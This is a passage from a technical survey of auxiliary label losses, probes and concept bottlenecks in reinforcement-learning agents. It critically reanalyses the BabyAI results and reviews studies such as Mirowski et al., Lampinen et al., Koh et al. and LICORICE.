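| MIXED-2 | Colour | 0.67 | 0.68 | +0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| MIXED-2 | Type | 0.12 | 0.25 | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| MIXED-2 | Both | 0.14 | 0.40 | +0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |
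| BEFORE (REPEAT) | Colour | 0.45 | 0.59 | +0.14 | −0.14 to 0.42 |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | Type | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.12 |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | Both | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.03 |
| MIXED-3 | Colour | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 |
| MIXED-3 | Type | 0.07 | 0.24 | +0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| MIXED-3 | Both | 0.13 | 0.33 | +0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The Aware agent did better than the Baseline in ten of the twelve tests, with an average success rate of 0.40 against 0.32. When the object was new in both respects, the Aware agent's success rate in MIXED-2 was 0.40, against 0.14 for the Baseline, but in BEFORE (REPEAT) it was only 0.11, against 0.28. BEFORE (REPEAT) is also the level where the Aware agent seemed to do better on familiar objects.

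The published discussion doesn't match these numbers well. Van der Meer and colleagues write that in the two complex levels, BEFORE (REPEAT) and MIXED-3, the Aware agent was significantly faster with a new colour and otherwise comparable to the Baseline. But in MIXED-3 the Aware agent was slightly slower with a new colour (45.1 steps against 44.0), and in BEFORE (REPEAT) the difference of about 10 steps is well within the variation between runs. The cases they call comparable include the two best-supported gains in the table and the fall from 0.28 to 0.11.

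They also argue that an agent can fully exploit instructions only when they are complex enough, because the Aware agent gained more in MIXED-2 than in BEFORE. This argument rests on a single comparison, since the gain is the same in both levels with a new type (0.13) and with a new colour (0.01). The results from the two most complex levels are also inconclusive because they conflict with each other.

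Objects of a new type were far harder for both agents than objects of a new colour. Surprisingly, both agents found an object with a new type and a new colour slightly easier than one with a new type and a familiar colour, in all four levels. Perhaps a familiar colour on a new type of object misleads the agent, but the experiment didn't test this.

Even after the large gain in MIXED-2, the agent still performs poorly. The researchers propose adding distractor objects in future work, which suggests that the grid held only the targets. If so, visiting the two objects in random order would succeed half the time, and neither agent did that well with a new type of object. In MIXED-3, a random order would succeed one time in six, or 0.17. With a new type of object, the Baseline scored below that and the Aware agent scored above it.

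### How much twelve comparisons can establish

Four of the twelve intervals exclude zero, three of them in the Aware agent's favour, but some of these results could be due to chance. If the auxiliary loss had no effect, each interval would still have a one in twenty chance of excluding zero, and the chance of at least one doing so in twelve independent comparisons would be 46 per cent. A standard correction widens the intervals so that all twelve should contain the true differences 95 per cent of the time. After this correction, only the interval for the gain in MIXED-3 with both properties new still excludes zero, running from 0.03 to 0.37.

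The comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained agents faced all three changes within a level. One lucky training run could therefore improve three rows of the table. Results in BabyAI can vary widely between runs. Hui and colleagues used ten seeds for each of their reinforcement-learning results, and one version of their agent needed an average of 611,000 episodes to master a simple level, with a standard deviation of 760,000. They treated a difference as significant only at the 1 per cent level.

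The intervals also depend on how the researchers calculated their standard deviations. Some software divides by the number of runs instead of that number minus one, which understates the spread when there are only three runs. If that happened here, every interval should be 22 per cent wider, and the interval for the largest gain, in MIXED-2, would include zero. With more than three seeds, the intervals would be narrower.

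In the row behind that largest gain (the Aware agent in MIXED-2 with both properties new), either the total of 47,000 frames (time steps) or the average episode length of 40.5 steps is probably a misprint. Dividing total frames by average episode length gives roughly 900 in the other 23 rows, presumably the number of test episodes, but 1,160 in this one. The row's success rate of 0.40 may still be correct.

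The conclusion that the effect differs between levels is less affected by these doubts than the others. With both properties new, the Aware agent gained 0.20 in MIXED-3 and lost 0.17 in BEFORE (REPEAT). The gap between the two effects is 0.37, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.50. Picking the two most different levels exaggerates the contrast, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

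It is unclear why BEFORE (REPEAT) is the exception. It is the only level where the labels omit something the agent must remember, which is how many visits remain. It is also the only level that neither agent had mastered before the tests began. Either difference could matter, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### From failures to timeouts

Van der Meer and colleagues also report that when the Aware agent faced an unfamiliar object in the two complex levels, it failed outright less often than the Baseline but timed out more often. When they watched the trained agent, it actively avoided the familiar object but in most cases never reached the other one.

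Their explanation is that the agent has learned not to visit the familiar object first but can't identify the unfamiliar one. Suppose the instruction is to visit an unknown object and then a red ball. An agent that heads for the only thing it recognises reaches the ball too early and fails. An agent that has learned to keep away from the ball until it has visited the first object avoids that mistake, but if it can't find the first object, it wanders until time runs out.

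The researchers conclude that training with the classifier helped the agent understand its environment. The behaviour they describe suggests a better grasp of the order of visits, but it would also fit a simpler habit of avoiding any familiar object that isn't the current target. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the agent's hidden state recorded while it wandered, but the researchers don't report the classifier's accuracy in these tests.

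The paper reports no failure or timeout rates for the tests with unfamiliar objects, so the size of the shift from failures to timeouts is unknown. Episode lengths offer a partial check, since a failure ends an episode early and an episode that times out runs to the limit. In BEFORE (REPEAT), the average episode with both properties new grew from 75.6 to 97.4 steps, as one would expect if timeouts replaced failures. In MIXED-3, it shrank slightly, from 70.4 to 67.5, but the Aware agent also succeeded more often there, which shortens episodes and could hide the same shift.

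On familiar instructions in BEFORE (REPEAT), timeouts instead fell by more than half, so the auxiliary loss didn't always make the agent more hesitant. Its effect on timeouts seems to depend on whether the agent recognises the objects.

### Asking for the target less often

A last experiment reduced labelling by having the agent classify its target at most three times per episode instead of at every step. The researchers wanted a more realistic signal, because a human teacher would ask a learner what it was doing only now and then. Training took much longer in this setting, so they ran only BEFORE and MIXED-2.

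An episode in these levels lasts about 11 steps, so the sparse version supplied roughly a quarter of the labels. The experiment did not include a sweep over β, so the sparse version is its closest substitute for testing a second strength of the auxiliary loss, although answering rarely is not quite the same as answering at every step with a smaller loss weight.

The sparse agents still completed every episode on the trained levels. Newly trained probes predicted their targets less accurately from the sparse agents' hidden states than from those of the standard Aware agents, but the sparse agents' hidden states differed somewhat from the Baseline's. Van der Meer and colleagues say performance was equal because the change in classification did not affect the agent itself. That can't be literally true, because the classifier's gradient passes through the agent's network and the hidden states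 did differ.

With unfamiliar objects, the sparse agents did better than the standard Aware agents in five of six cases:

| Level | What is new | Baseline | Sparse | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | Colour | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| BEFORE | Type | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| BEFORE | Both | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MIXED-2 | Colour | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MIXED-2 | Type | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MIXED-2 | Both | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

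The value 0.81 is almost certainly the sparse result for a new colour in BEFORE, mislabelled in the published results as a new type. The results list two sparse rows for a new type in BEFORE and none for a new colour. The row with 0.81 is where the colour row belongs, and its value is close to the other colour results.

The researchers suggest that the sparse agents may balance interpretability and efficiency. If so, a little pressure towards readable states would help an agent generalize, while more pressure would make the states easier to read but somewhat reduce generalization. The theory of competing objectives allows for this pattern, and the averages fit it. The evidence is weak, though, because the gains over the standard Aware agent range from 0.03 to 0.11, and that agent's own runs had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13 in the two cases with the largest improvements in BEFORE.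 The sparse agents' results don't include standard deviations for success.

Episode lengths changed more than success did. In BEFORE with a new type, the average length fell from 54.4 steps to 31.3, while success rose by only 7 percentage points. Replacing a timeout with a success saves at most the step limit, so seven more successes per hundred episodes could explain a 23-step drop in the average only if the limit were above 300. The sparse agents may instead have failed outright more often where the standard Aware agents timed out. This would partly reverse the shift from failures to timeouts, but it is a guess without the failure rates.

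### Two accounts of the same results

Van der Meer and colleagues report a "shift in zero-shot performance" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they describe the modified agents as more general and suggest that the labels help them separate objects. The abstract's description is better. The Aware agents generalized better on average, but in one of the four levels they did worse whenever the type of object was new, and the difference between levels is better supported than most of the individual gains.

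The conclusion also mentions a "minimal impact on the policy itself". This fits the success rates in the three levels that both agents had mastered, but fits poorly with their behavior when the objects were new, where one agent went to the wrong object and the other avoided it until time ran out.

The explanation in terms of separating objects goes further than the evidence. Nobody altered the part of the hidden state that encodes the current target to see whether the agent would head for a different object, so the experiment did not test whether the agent's actions depend on that encoding. The Aware agent may use the information that the classifier reads to choose its actions, or it may have benefited less directly, for instance because the extra gradient stabilised its training. A third agent, trained to name a fact irrelevant to the task, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

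No replication appears to have been published, and the network is no longer the best on the platform. In the same year, Hui and colleagues found that removing a pooling step, which discards visual detail, from the standard agent cut the training episodes it needed on one simple level from 1.3 million to 381,000. The Aware agent's advantage in learning speed was small by comparison, and labels might help less, or not at all, in a network that learns well without them.

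*Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses BabyAI, including a level in which the agent must go to several objects in a given order. Its training and test tasks differ in how they combine features and instructions, whereas van der Meer's tests introduced properties the agent had never seen. An agent may handle a new pairing of a known colour and a known type but fail when the type itself is new, so success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the other.

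## Experiments that add labels to help agents learn

Most researchers who give a reinforcement-learning agent extra things to predict want it to learn faster. An agent may wander through a maze for hundreds of steps before it reaches the goal, and until then it has little evidence about which of its actions were good. A label gives the network something to learn from at every step. Hidden states that are easier to interpret are at most a by-product of this work, but several studies also examined the agents' hidden states or their behaviour in new situations. Agents without the labels often do badly on the tasks in these studies, so the experiments can show benefits that would be hard to see in BabyAI, where scores are near-perfect.

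### Predicting depth in a maze

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents to find their way through 3D mazes from colour images. By their count, only two earlier papers had studied auxiliary tasks in deep reinforcement learning. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit along the way. After reaching the goal, an agent restarted at a random place, so its score depended on how often it could return before time ran out. The goal stayed in the same place in two "static" mazes and moved between episodes in two "random goal" mazes. In a fifth maze, shaped like the letter I, the goal was in one of four arms.

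One side head predicted the distance to the surfaces in view. The researchers reduced the view to a grid of 4 by 16 points and sorted distances into eight bands, so the head made 64 eight-way classifications at each step. Another predicted "loop closure", a return to a place visited earlier in the episode. Its label was 1 if the agent was within one square of an earlier position and had moved at least two squares away in between. Both heads had a hidden layer of 128 units, so training did not require the labels to be linearly readable.

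The table compares a plain agent that has an LSTM memory (called LSTM A3C after its training algorithm) to an agent that also predicted depth from its memory. Scores are averages over the best five of 64 training runs. Position accuracy is how often a linear classifier correctly identified the agent's square in the maze, measured for the single best agent of each kind.

| Maze | Score, LSTM A3C | Score, depth-predicting | Position accuracy, LSTM A3C | Position accuracy, depth-predicting |
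|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static 1 (small) | 98 | 119 | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Static 2 (large) | 153 | 200 | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Random Goal 1 (small) | 65 | 96 | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Random Goal 2 (large) | 57 | 103 | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-maze | 244 | 268 | 87.8% | 62.3% |

The depth-predicting agent scored higher everywhere and beat a professional game player in both static mazes. But unlike the other agent, it also had a second memory layer and received its own velocity, previous action and previous reward as inputs.

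A fairer comparison keeps those additions and removes only the auxiliary losses. Mirowski and colleagues measure performance by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly and reaches a high final score. Depth prediction raised that area from 60 to 158 in Static 2, from 46 to 71 in Random Goal 1 and from 143 to 204 in the I-maze. However, the agents without depth prediction also trained on different rewards. Their training was unstable unless rewards were clipped, which made an apple worth as much as the goal. Depth prediction made training stable enough to use the true rewards, so some of its benefit may have come from letting the agent learn that goals are worth more than apples.

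Averaging the best five of 64 runs also favours agents whose results vary widely. Each run used randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 64 average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Two kinds of agent with the same mean score but standard deviations of 10 and 20 would have top-five averages about 18 points apart. This effect is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because the agents with auxiliary losses did well in a larger share of the 64 runs.

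### Why eight bands worked better than exact distances

The researchers also trained agents to predict depth as a number, using squared error as the loss, and those agents did worse. They attribute this to squared error assuming a single most likely value. Suppose a point in the image lies on the edge of a doorway and is equally likely to be at distance 0.2 (the frame) or 0.7 (the wall of the next room). The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.45, where there is no surface. A classifier can assign half its probability to each of the bands containing those two distances. Coarse bands may also be quicker to learn, and an auxiliary loss is most useful if the network learns the auxiliary task much earlier than the main one.

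Giving the agent true depth as an extra input worked even less well than having it predict depth as a number. The input provides depth without error, so the benefit of predicting depth seems to come from what the network must compute to predict it from colour, rather than from the depth information itself.

### Higher scores with less readable positions

The position classifier was trained with a stop-gradient, so its loss did not shape the agents' hidden states. Even so, in four mazes, position was easier to decode from the depth-predicting agent. Training an agent with labels for one fact can thus coincide with more accurate decoding of another. However, the paper gives no position accuracy for the larger agent without auxiliary losses, so the extra memory and the velocity input may explain some or all of the improvement.

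In the I-maze the pattern reversed. The best LSTM A3C agent scored 203 with a position accuracy of 87.8 per cent, and the best depth-predicting agent scored 269 with 62.3 per cent. The gap in score was smaller among the top five runs, at 244 against 268. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the maze's symmetry makes exact position unnecessary. Diagonally opposite arms require the same sequence of turns, so an agent can use one routine for both. Plots of the memory states are consistent with this explanation, since the LSTM A3C agent's states formed four clusters, one per goal location, while those of a larger agent trained on depth and loop closure formed two.

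Another possible explanation is that information about position moved to a layer the classifier did not read. The classifier read only the last memory layer, and the larger agents had two.

Adding more auxiliary losses did not raise scores further. In all five mazes, an agent that predicted loop closure and made two separate depth predictions scored lower than the agent with one depth prediction. In Random Goal 2, its position could be decoded more accurately (81.5 per cent against 72.4), but its score was lower (91 against 103). These are small differences between selected runs, but they are a reason not to treat decodability as a proxy for skill.

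The agents' behaviour also differed in ways the score does not capture. In Random Goal 1, the depth-predicting agent was faster than LSTM A3C at returning to a goal it had already found (7.1 seconds on average, against 9.2) but slower to find the goal the first time (14.0 seconds, against 11.1). The slower first search may be misleading, because the depth-predicting agent found the goal in all 100 test episodes, while LSTM A3C found it in only 85, presumably the easier ones.

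### Labels that decide which feature an agent uses

Faster learning could explain most of these gains, but it could not explain the result of an experiment in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022).

Their agents had to pick the odd one out of four objects. For example, one object might be the only green one, while every other property appeared in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent had to compare all four objects to tell which was unique. A side head had to produce a sentence about the situation by classifying one word at a time, and its loss was the sum of the cross-entropies for the words. Some sentences described the object next to the agent. Others followed the agent's choice and explained why it was right or wrong, for instance because the object was uniquely striped. A program wrote the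 correct sentences during training, and the agents did not receive them in tests.

The researchers set the weight β to 0.033 in these experiments so that the explanation loss and the reinforcement-learning losses were roughly equal in size early in training.

Agents trained to predict the sentences chose correctly 91 per cent of the time in a 2D world and 93 per cent in a 3D one. Without the sentences, agents chose correctly 62 per cent and 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. The 2D agents without sentences had learned to use position fully and colour partly, but not shape or texture. In a simpler version of the task, where only position or colour could matter, the sentences did not help.

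In the next experiment, the correct object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could rely on any of the three and earn the same reward. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without sentences chose by colour 55 per cent of the time, by shape 24 per cent and by texture 15 per cent. Agents trained with sentences that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature 95.5 per cent of the time for colour, 87.5 per cent for shape and 86.2 per cent for texture.

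This is the clearest evidence that labels can steer an agent's behaviour as well as speed up its learning. The agents had the same design and training tasks, and only the sentences differed. If the labels had only sped up learning, the agents would have reached the usual preference for colour sooner. Instead, the agents that explained shape chose by shape, even though choosing by colour would have earned them just as much reward in training. Each condition had just three training runs, but the share of choices by shape rose by 63 percentage points, with standard deviations below 8.

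It is less clear how the labels had this effect. Predicting an object's shape forces the network to encode shape, and the policy may then use whatever is easiest to find in the hidden state. The sentences after each choice may also have taught the agent which feature mattered, because they named that feature as the reason the choice was right. Lampinen and colleagues write that no direct cue linked the reward to one feature rather than another. This is true of the reward itself, but the sentences did make that link. The experiment did not test the two kinds of sentence separately. The researchers also did not probe the hidden states, so it is unknown whether agents that explained shape still encoded colour.

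The result is a warning for anyone who adds a classifier only to make an agent readable, because the choice of labels can change what the agent does in unfamiliar situations even if its training score stays the same. The change is welcome if the labels name the feature the designer cares about, but labels that happen to track another feature could steer the agent towards that feature just as effectively.

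Labels also helped agents learn to experiment. In a harder task, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had three trials to discover which. In each of these trials, it could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture. A fourth trial offered ten times the reward. The training sentences named the feature that mattered, but in tests the agents had to find it themselves. Agents trained with sentences scored 90.5 per cent on the hard version, against 24.6 per cent for those trained without.

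### Controls for the effect of the sentences

An obvious worry is that any additional training signal would have done as well. Several controls count against this:

- **Observing instead of predicting.** Agents that received the sentences as inputs did no better than agents without them. Agents that both received and predicted the sentences did worse than agents that only predicted them, probably because they could copy the input to the output without learning anything about the objects.
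- **Irrelevant sentences.** Sentences drawn at random from all possible ones brought no benefit, so the effect is not just a result of giving the network more to do.
- **Sentences about the right room at the wrong time.** On about a tenth of steps, agents had to predict a randomly chosen sentence that could have been true in the current room, whatever they were doing. They learned the basic task much more slowly and did not learn the experimentation task at all.
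- **Reconstructing the image.** All the 2D agents in the main comparison also had to reproduce what they saw, which gives far more information per step than a sentence. That loss alone was not enough, and agents with sentences learned well without it.
- **Practice in place of prediction.** Some agents spent half their episodes fetching an object with a named property, such as "red". This taught them the properties but barely helped with the odd-one-out task.

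Lampinen and colleagues conclude from the third control that explanations should respond to what the agent does. But the agent also can't predict a randomly chosen sentence exactly, because it can't know which object the sentence will describe. Either the lower relevance or the lower predictability could explain the slower learning.

The reconstruction result fits the findings on depth. An auxiliary loss seems to help when it singles out information that the task requires and that the agent would otherwise be slow to find.

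### Better agents that are no easier to read

An auxiliary loss can also improve performance without making the facts of interest readable from the agent's hidden states. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) rewarded agents for visiting every object in a room, then tested what their hidden states recorded about those objects. The probe was a network that took an agent's hidden state and an English question, such as "What shape is the red object?", and gave a one-word answer. A stop-gradient kept the probe's training from changing the agent.

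Two of the agents had an auxiliary loss that trained them to predict the future, up to 16 steps ahead. One used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a classifier to distinguish the real future view from views taken from other episodes. The other, SimCore, learned to generate the future image. Another agent was trained without the stop-gradient, so the answers to the questions served as labels that shaped its hidden state. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with an agent that saw only blank images as a baseline.

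| Question | Blank images | No auxiliary loss | CPC | SimCore | Trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of an object | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a certain object? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many objects of a colour? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Colour of the object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

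The CPC and SimCore agents both collected more reward than the agent with no auxiliary loss, but the probe could name shapes and colours from the CPC agent's hidden states no better than from blank images. CPC's classification loss trains the agent to distinguish real future views from false ones, which may not require a record of every object's shape and colour. Drawing the false views from the same episode did not make the probe's answers more accurate.

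A different probe, however, could reconstruct a map of the room from above more accurately from the CPC agent's hidden states than from those of the agent with no auxiliary loss. CPC therefore made the room's layout easier to read from the hidden states, but colour and shape remained unreadable.

Das and colleagues used a far more powerful probe than a linear classifier. Its accuracy on the SimCore agent increased with the number of processing steps up to 12, then fell. For the agent with no auxiliary loss, no amount of computation helped, which suggests that the information was missing and not just hard to extract.

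Training on the answers gave the highest overall accuracy, but the margin over SimCore was small and came from a few kinds of question. The agent trained this way did worse than SimCore, and slightly worse than the blank-image baseline, on questions about whether a certain object was present. The researchers suggest that the different questions and the exploration task may have competed. If so, training a network on many labels at once can make even a labelled fact harder to decode from its hidden states.

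### Extra predictions that do not help

In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) compared auxiliary tasks in a simulation of a classic experiment in which a mouse must find a platform hidden under cloudy water. They trained ten agents on each task. Each agent's network had only 16 units per layer, and the only landmark was a poster on the north wall.

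Most tasks that required the agent to predict a number, such as the distance to the platform or the steps left in the episode, had no significant effect on performance, except for predicting the angle between the agent's heading and east. Tasks that required it to predict a category generally led to better final policies but slowed learning at the start. These included predicting which wall the agent faced, which quarter of the maze it was in, and whether turning left or right would make it face north sooner. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that categories are easier to predict than numbers and that the most useful tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. Their explanation fits the advantage of depth bands over exact distances, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

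The agents also differed in how they searched, which the average time to reach the platform does not show. Agents without auxiliary tasks often circled the maze at a fixed distance from the walls until they ran into the platform. Most agents with category labels hardly ever circled, even early in training. They got stuck more often at first, which explains their slow start, and later navigated by the landmark. The researchers identified these strategies with an image classifier that was right about 80 per cent of the time, and over 90 per cent when it only had to distinguish navigation by landmarks from everything else.

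Liu and Borisyuk scored how strongly individual units responded to the direction the agent faced. Both numerical and categorical auxiliary tasks raised this score, but most of the numerical ones did not improve performance. This suggests that an auxiliary loss can organise a hidden state without making the agent better at its task, although the score describes single units and isn't a probe's accuracy.

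All these comparisons updated the network on batches of 1,600 steps. With batches of 3,200, agents without any auxiliary task also learned good policies, because the gradient was less noisy. When an experiment finds that labels help, part of the reason may therefore be that the researchers trained the main task under poor conditions.

In other experiments, extra predictions clearly hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) analysed a large collection of candidate losses and found that reconstructing the state helped agents that saw images but hurt agents that received a short list of numbers describing their situation. For agents given numbers, some common choices, such as predicting the reward, could be "very detrimental". Such a list may already be close to the form the policy needs, which would leave less for an auxiliary loss to improve.

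An auxiliary task that is closely related to the main task isn't necessarily useful. In *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022), agents learned to predict what would happen under various policies. Even predictions about a policy that acts at random usually improved learning. Predictions about the policy the agent was learning for its main task tended to be among the less useful, and sometimes the agent did worse with them than with no auxiliary task.

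### Heading for the goal and stopping there

Labels may improve one part of a task and leave the rest almost unchanged. In *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021) trained simulated robots to go to a given point in an unfamiliar building without satellite positioning or a compass. The point might be 5 metres north and 3 metres west of the start, and a robot succeeded only if it stopped within 36 centimetres of it. Auxiliary losses trained the robots to estimate their position and heading as numbers rather than classes.

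Removing these losses lowered performance by roughly 45 points out of 100 on a score that combines success with route efficiency. Robots without these losses still made good progress towards the goal but did not detect when they had arrived, so a measure of progress alone would not have shown most of the labels' contribution.

Grande and colleagues used auxiliary losses to train the hidden state to encode the robot's position. They found that the robot did not learn to stop reliably unless they also fed the predicted position and heading back into the policy.

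## Agents that must act through predicted labels

The robots that Grande and colleagues trained received their own predicted position as an input, but their policy could still use the rest of the hidden state. A concept bottleneck takes the rest away. One part of the network, g, turns the observation s into predicted labels, which this literature calls concepts. A second part, f, chooses the action from the labels alone:

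π(s) = f(g(s)).

In a grid world, g might take an image and output four labels (column 2, row 3, facing right, door closed), and f would use them to choose a move.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Early versions of this design became less popular because ordinary neural networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it for two image-recognition tasks. One model predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, from knee x-rays and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. The other predicted 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour, and used them to distinguish 200 species.

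There are three ways to train g, which predicts the labels from the image, and f, which predicts the answer from the labels. Independent training fits f to the true labels, so f receives g's predictions only after training. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once on L_task + β L_class, so the task loss can also change g's outputs. The joint model approaches an ordinary network trained without the labels as β approaches zero, and the sequential model as β grows.

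The table compares the results with those of a standard network with the same design but no labels, and with those of a network with a side head. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
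| Side head | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on x-rays. On birds, even the joint version made more errors than the standard network, while the side head made fewer. However, the bottlenecks were easier to read, getting 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9 per cent for linear probes fitted to the standard network.

Koh and colleagues analysed a linear case that suggests when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the target depends only on k labels, which in turn depend on d inputs, and let σ_Y² and σ_C² be the noise variances of the target and the labels. With plenty of training data, the independent bottleneck's excess error, divided by the standard model's, is at most

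((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 labels, 100 inputs and ten times as much noise in the target as in the labels, the ratio is at most 0.18. The x-ray results are consistent with this, since the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. But the formula assumes that the labels contain everything the target depends on.

A bottleneck can also make a model less reliant on misleading cues. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds in the test, the standard network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and g is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

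### Correcting labels at test time

Because f acts on the labels, a person who spots a wrong one can correct it and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated a person who always knows the true value. Correcting two of the ten x-ray labels cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck did best because its f had learned from true labels. It did slightly worse than the others when no labels were corrected.

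The benefit of replacing predicted labels with true ones depended on β. The joint x-ray model in the table used β = 1. Another joint model, trained with β = 0.01, performed slightly worse when given the true labels. Its f had evidently learned to rely on something in g's outputs other than the findings they were supposed to represent.

The form of the labels also affected how well correction worked. The joint bird model passed unbounded scores to f, and no score obviously meant "true", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. A version that passed probabilities instead responded better to correction, but before any correction it misidentified 22.4 per cent of birds, compared with 19.9 per cent for the version that passed scores. Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the task and on the labels is not enough to tell how well correction will work.

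### Fewer labels for reinforcement learning

CPM, a method Zabounidis and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an agent's bottleneck on L_RL + β L_class, where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss and L_class is the classification loss. It needs the correct labels for every state. A simulator can supply them easily, but labeling by hand is impractical because an agent may pass through millions of states in training.

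Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, split the training into rounds so that the agent needs far fewer labels. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm keeps a random 2 or 10 per cent of the states, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
2. Five label predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, make predictions for the stored states, and an annotator labels the states on which they disagree most.
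3. g trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. g is frozen while PPO trains f on the reward.

The improved policy reaches states that the old one did not reach, so the next round collects labels for those states. The procedure resembles sequential training repeated two to five times. In step 4, the policy's reward does not change g. When a label has a fixed set of values, f receives only the most probable value.

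The table compares LICORICE with CPM over five training runs each. Label error is the share of wrong labels, except in PixelCartPole, a pole-balancing task, where it is the mean squared error.

| Environment | Labels used, LICORICE | Reward | Label error | Labels used, CPM | Reward | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 4 million | 100% | 0.01 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 4 million | 100% | 0% |
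| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 1 million | 97% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 15 million | 100% | 0% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 10 million | 100% | 0% |

Ye and colleagues set 100 per cent in these percentages at the reward of a PPO agent that received the true labels as its input, so the table shows that learning to predict the labels barely reduced the reward. It doesn't show how much reward the bottleneck loses compared with an unrestricted policy. Pong is an exception, because the reference agent scored 21, the game's maximum, and no unrestricted policy could have beaten it.

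In Pong, LICORICE earned 99 per cent of the reward with only 1,000 labels, even though 65 per cent of the labels it predicted were wrong. Pong's seven labels describe the ball and the paddle. Each has between 88 and 704 possible values, and a prediction that misses by one pixel counts as wrong, so many of the errors may have been harmless. But f trained on g's predictions, so it could also have learned to compensate for consistent mistakes. If g always put the ball ten pixels too far left, f could still play perfectly, but the labels would mislead anyone who read them. In PixelCartPole, small errors greatly reduced the reward. Three simpler ways of choosing which 500 states to label left a squared error of 0.07 to 0.10, and those agents earned only 23 to 36 per cent of the reward.

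To test the effect of correcting labels, Ye and colleagues corrupted them, for instance by randomly changing each one with 20 per cent probability, and then restored the true values one label at a time. Reward fell sharply with the corruption and recovered as they restored more labels. This shows that f responds sensibly to the labels, but the errors were artificial. If f has adapted to g's own mistakes, those might be harder to repair.

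Replacing the human annotator with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, worked moderately well in the two small grid worlds, where agents earned 83 per cent of the reward in DoorKey and 88 per cent in DynamicObstacles. In the other three environments, agents earned less than a quarter of the reward. Newer models may label images more accurately.

### Which labels to include

Ye and colleagues chose their labels by hand. Raman and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could choose labels using their criterion that labels should separate states with different Q-values. The algorithm selected a quarter of the candidate labels in each of five environments, including one that simulates a diabetes patient who needs insulin doses. They compared its selections with random choice and two simple rules, measuring reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

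When the chosen labels were always correct, the algorithm beat the best alternative by 159 per cent in CartPole, 44 per cent in the insulin task, 28 per cent in MiniGrid and 5 per cent in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the labels, the algorithm or a variant designed for noisy labels was the best or close to it in all four environments tested.

In MiniGrid, more accurate labels made the agent learn faster, while having more labels raised the reward it could eventually reach. In CartPole, an agent with only two labels scored no more than 38, and one with 85 per cent label accuracy scored no more than 43. An agent with three labels and 95 per cent accuracy could reach 77.

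Raman and colleagues found that 95 per cent accuracy was not enough in Pong, though LICORICE tolerated far more errors in the same game. This is probably because Raman and colleagues' labels are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paddle is above the centre. A wrong answer can put the paddle on the wrong side of the screen, while an error in an exact position may be only one pixel.

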